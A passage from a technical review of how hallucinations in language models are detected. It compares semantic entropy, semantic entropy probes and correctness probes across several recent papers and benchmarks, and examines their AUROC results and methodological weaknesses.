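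These results don't settle whether correctness is a better training target than uncertainty, because the baselines include semantic entropy itself but no semantic entropy probe. On long texts, semantic entropy also relies on another model to write good questions about each claim, which Han and colleagues point out is hard for complex claims. Its lower scores may therefore be due more to poor questions than to any weakness of uncertainty as a signal. A fair test would train two probes on the same hidden states for the same claims, one with labels from semantic entropy and the other with labels from fact-checkers. Reporting confident errors separately would also help, because a correctness probe should have its biggest advantage there.

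### From reading neurons to changing them

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. Researchers can check for this by changing the hidden state and seeing whether the model's output changes.

In *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, Han and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from only a few neurons, meaning individual numbers in the hidden state. They used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the quantity that training minimises and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. These sparse probes predicted semantic entropy as well as probes that used every neuron. Intervening on the selected neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers, so the neurons influence uncertainty and don't merely correlate with it.

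But changing a model's uncertainty doesn't make its answers truer. If an intervention lowers semantic entropy while the model still lacks the answer, it turns a confabulation into a confident error, which semantic entropy can no longer detect. Han and colleagues warn in the factuality probe paper that attackers could use such methods to make a model more confident in false statements.

That paper also has an experiment aimed at truth rather than uncertainty. The researchers picked five neurons per model from the weights of their factuality probes, and fixed them at values towards the extreme of the range they had seen for true claims. The share of true claims in the models' biographies rose in all four models:

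| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.286 | 0.316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.568 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.606 | 0.627 |

A model can raise this score by making fewer claims. LongFact's score, which also penalises omissions, rose too, by 0.015 for the 3B model and 0.034 for the 8B model, the only two with reported results. But each test used only ten people or topics. In these ten biographies, the 8B model was more accurate than the 70B model before any intervention, while in the main experiment's 30 biographies it was far less accurate (0.541 against 0.714). Results vary so much between samples that gains of 0.02 to 0.07 need to be confirmed in a larger test, preferably one that also fixes five randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

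## Tests by other groups and competing detectors

Another Oxford group has made part of the comparison that OATML's work on long texts lacks, but on short answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Edward Phillips and colleagues in the Department of Engineering Science trained semantic entropy probes and correctness probes on the same questions. Both were logistic regressions that took as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any text.

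### The closest repeat of the 2024 tests

The researchers used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They took questions from TriviaQA and BioASQ, which also appear in the 2024 tests, and from MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions converted from multiple choice to open questions. They used 700 questions from each set for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.

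The table shows AUROCs for detecting false answers, averaged over the four models. The "answer probability" column is a baseline that uses only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Question set | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.662 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
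| MedicalQA | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Semantic entropy, which used ten samples, did best on all three sets. The correctness probe beat the semantic entropy probe on two of them and tied with it on BioASQ. On MedicalQA, where the models got about a fifth of the questions right, the semantic entropy probe did slightly worse than the baseline.

The correctness probe scored higher than the semantic entropy probe in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The semantic entropy probe scored higher in the other three, all on BioASQ, which has many yes-no questions, so it may again have benefited from recognising the type of question. With only 150 test questions, a single score typically has a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the individual gaps are smaller than that, so the averages are better evidence.

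The probes were also trained on 700 examples and read one layer, compared with 2,000 examples and five layers in 2024. This could explain some of the low scores, but it applied to both kinds of probe, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

### How common confident errors are

With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy was at or near zero for a large share of the questions, including some the model answered wrongly. The correctness probe gave these answers more varied scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. On this model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy. But the effect of confident errors evidently depends on the model, since semantic entropy led by about 0.07 on both Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and the two methods tied on Gemma 3 4B.

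Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often models make such errors on questions they can answer. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they asked these questions again with differently worded, realistic prompts, such as a user's request for help or an instruction to stick to verifiable facts. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B now got between 4% and 11% of them wrong.

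Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the share for Mistral 7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. For the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, the shares were 23% and 31%.

These shares exclude errors on questions that the model never gets right, though a model can be confidently wrong about those too. "High certainty" means falling on the certain side of a threshold, which is a looser standard than giving the same answer every time. Simhi and colleagues used the 2023 formula for semantic entropy, which OATML later replaced, so the exact percentages might change with the newer one. Still, the confident errors don't look like noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different sets of prompts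 overlapped by 16%, compared with 5% for equally sized random selections of errors.

A linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones did almost as well on the confident errors as on errors in general. Methods based on certainty did much worse, partly because the researchers had selected exactly the errors that measures of certainty miss. The probe's result is more informative because it shows that the hidden states differed between these confident errors and correct answers.

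### Choosing when to answer

Confident errors are a particular problem for a system that keeps its error rate below a limit by answering only when the risk score is below a threshold. Suppose 60 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12 of them wrong. Any threshold that lets the system answer at all lets it answer all 60, so no threshold can bring the error rate below 20%.

In tests of Ministral 8B on BioASQ, Phillips and colleagues found that a system using entropy alone could not bring its error rate below 15% without declining nearly every question. Adding the correctness probe's score lowered that limit.

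They combined the scores with a second logistic regression whose only inputs are the uncertainty score and the correctness probe's output. The paper calls the gains in AUROC consistent, but its detailed results are more mixed. Adding the correctness probe to ten-sample semantic entropy improved the AUROC in only five of 12 cases, all with Qwen or Gemma. The average AUROC over the four models rose by about 0.01 on TriviaQA and fell by 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two datasets.

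The training procedure may be the cause. The researchers fitted the combination on the same questions they used to train the correctness probe, and a probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones. The combination would then give the probe too much weight.

Combining the two probes still takes only one pass through the model. The combination beat the semantic entropy probe alone in nine of 12 cases. It also beat the correctness probe alone in nine, but its average gain over that probe across all 12 was only about 0.01. Adding a semantic entropy probe to an existing correctness probe therefore helps little, at least on familiar questions.

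The researchers also measured how far the actual error rate was from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the average gap was 0.215 with semantic entropy alone and 0.057 with the combination. For Qwen3 4B on BioASQ, it rose from 0.197 to 0.389. These gaps are probably quite unstable, because the threshold was set on 150 questions and a 5% target therefore depends on a handful of errors.

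### Whether correctness probes can transfer

All of these tests were in-distribution, so they leave open the main claim of Kossen and colleagues, that semantic entropy probes hold up better on unfamiliar questions. An independent repeat of that comparison is hard to find. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, a 2024 workshop paper by Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, compared entropy-based methods with correctness probes. Phillips and colleagues cite it for two findings, neither of which concerns transfer: entropy-based methods do better on factual questions, and the two kinds of score are only moderately correlated.

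Newer evidence addresses half of the problem, namely why correctness probes transfer poorly. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER). They also trained probes on three of the four datasets together and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the average transfer AUROC for the five instruction-tuned models.

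| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Varied training data helped a lot, roughly as Kossen and colleagues' conjecture about dataset-specific cues predicts. But three older GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05.

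In the same paper, reducing Qwen2 7B's hidden state from 3,584 numbers to five before training the probe raised its transfer score on SciQ from 0.50 to 0.64, presumably because a probe with fewer weights can fit fewer quirks of its training set.

The gain may be somewhat overstated. TruthfulQA is an odd dataset to train on alone, while SciQ and CommonsenseQA both began as multiple-choice questions, so a probe trained on one has an advantage on the other. Cho and colleagues also didn't test how well semantic entropy probes transfer. A correctness probe trained on varied questions might outperform a semantic entropy probe, or the latter might improve just as much with the same data. Still, the poor transfer of correctness probes in 2024 now seems at least partly due to training them on a single dataset.

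### A benchmark with a misleading label

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 16 detectors and 17 datasets for question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. One detector is called SEP, but it is not the semantic entropy probe. Its average AUROC on question answering was 0.810 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.648 with Qwen3 8B.

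The paper's overview of the methods says that SEP learns from semantic entropy, but the appendix on implementation describes a correctness probe. The detector joins the hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, and fits a logistic regression whose target is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. The appendix is the better guide to what the researchers ran, since it gives the exact target and the formula for the score.

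The scores of 0.810 and 0.648 come from probes trained on correctness labels, so they don't measure how well semantic entropy works as a training target, and it is a mistake to cite them as results for semantic entropy probes. They do show how much a correctness probe's score depends on the way it is built. SAPLMA, which trains a small neural network on the same labels, scored 0.810 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.809 on Qwen3 8B. Its lead of 0.16 on Qwen is larger than any average lead between semantic entropy probes and correctness probes in the 2024 tests.

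Semantic entropy itself did badly in this benchmark. With Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA it scored 0.791, while Phillips and colleagues got 0.884 with the same model and dataset. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and weighted each by the probability of its whole text, without correcting for length. With long answers, those probabilities differ so much that one sample can take nearly all the weight and push the entropy towards zero even when the answers disagree. That would explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 and 0.52 on the two Llama models in mathematics, where the answers are step-by-step solutions.

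There are two other reasons to treat the benchmark as rough. None of the hundreds of scores in its per-dataset results is below 0.5, although detectors close to chance should sometimes score lower. The researchers may have reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would inflate the weakest detectors' scores. The detector HaloScope also has identical percentage scores, to two decimal places, for two different Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, which looks like a copying error.

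### Newer detectors

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained a detector to spot invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. It scores each token as the model writes, so a service could highlight a suspicious name immediately or stop the model before it builds on the mistake. On long texts written by Llama 3.3 70B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

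This is a correctness method, like OATML's factuality probes, and neither comparison includes a semantic entropy probe, so it is unclear how much of the 0.19 lead comes from the choice of target.

Phillips also co-wrote *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which still targets uncertainty but in more detail than a high or low label. It trains a small model to predict, before the language model answers, the distribution of meanings its answers would have.

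Unlike semantic entropy, a full distribution over answers could in principle show whether a particular answer is typical or an outlier. It would not help when a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer, because an accurate prediction of that distribution would put all the probability on that answer.

The Bayesian estimator by Ciosek and colleagues still draws too many samples to run with as little computation as probes, but, unlike probes, it doesn't need access to the model's hidden states.

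### Common misconceptions

The gap between the two approaches is widest on TruthfulQA. In one of Cho and colleagues' analyses, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while correctness probes had 0.77 to 0.92. Their comparison of four models gives similar figures, 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.80 to 0.94 for the probes. The average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both are close to zero, so a model's sampled answers to a question rarely differed in meaning, whether they were right or wrong.

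The researchers drew five samples at temperature 0.7, whereas Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. Answers vary less at the lower temperature, so the researchers' version of semantic entropy was probably weaker than it could have been.

A bigger problem is that the two methods were given different tasks. The probes had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers supplied with the dataset, one of each per question, while semantic entropy depends on answers the model generates itself. A misconception may be easier to detect in a supplied answer than in the model's own output, and Cho and colleagues say that extending their results to the model's own answers remains an open problem. They did rule out some simple shortcuts. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and probes still worked on paraphrased answers.

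Cho and colleagues also trained probes on semantic entropy and report that these failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, but they give no score. The failure is unsurprising if nearly every question has an entropy close to zero, because the labels then vary too little for a probe to learn much from them.

Reading hidden states gave little advantage on ordinary questions. With Qwen2 7B, the P(True) method, which asks the model whether an answer is true, had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. A detector that compares the hidden state with the averages for correct and incorrect answers had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on the same datasets. On TruthfulQA, however, P(True) scored 0.48 and the hidden-state detector scored 0.93.

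Defenders of semantic entropy can fairly reply that Farquhar and colleagues offered it only for confabulations, so a low score on TruthfulQA confirms a limit they had already stated. That doesn't help a user who needs to catch both kinds of error.
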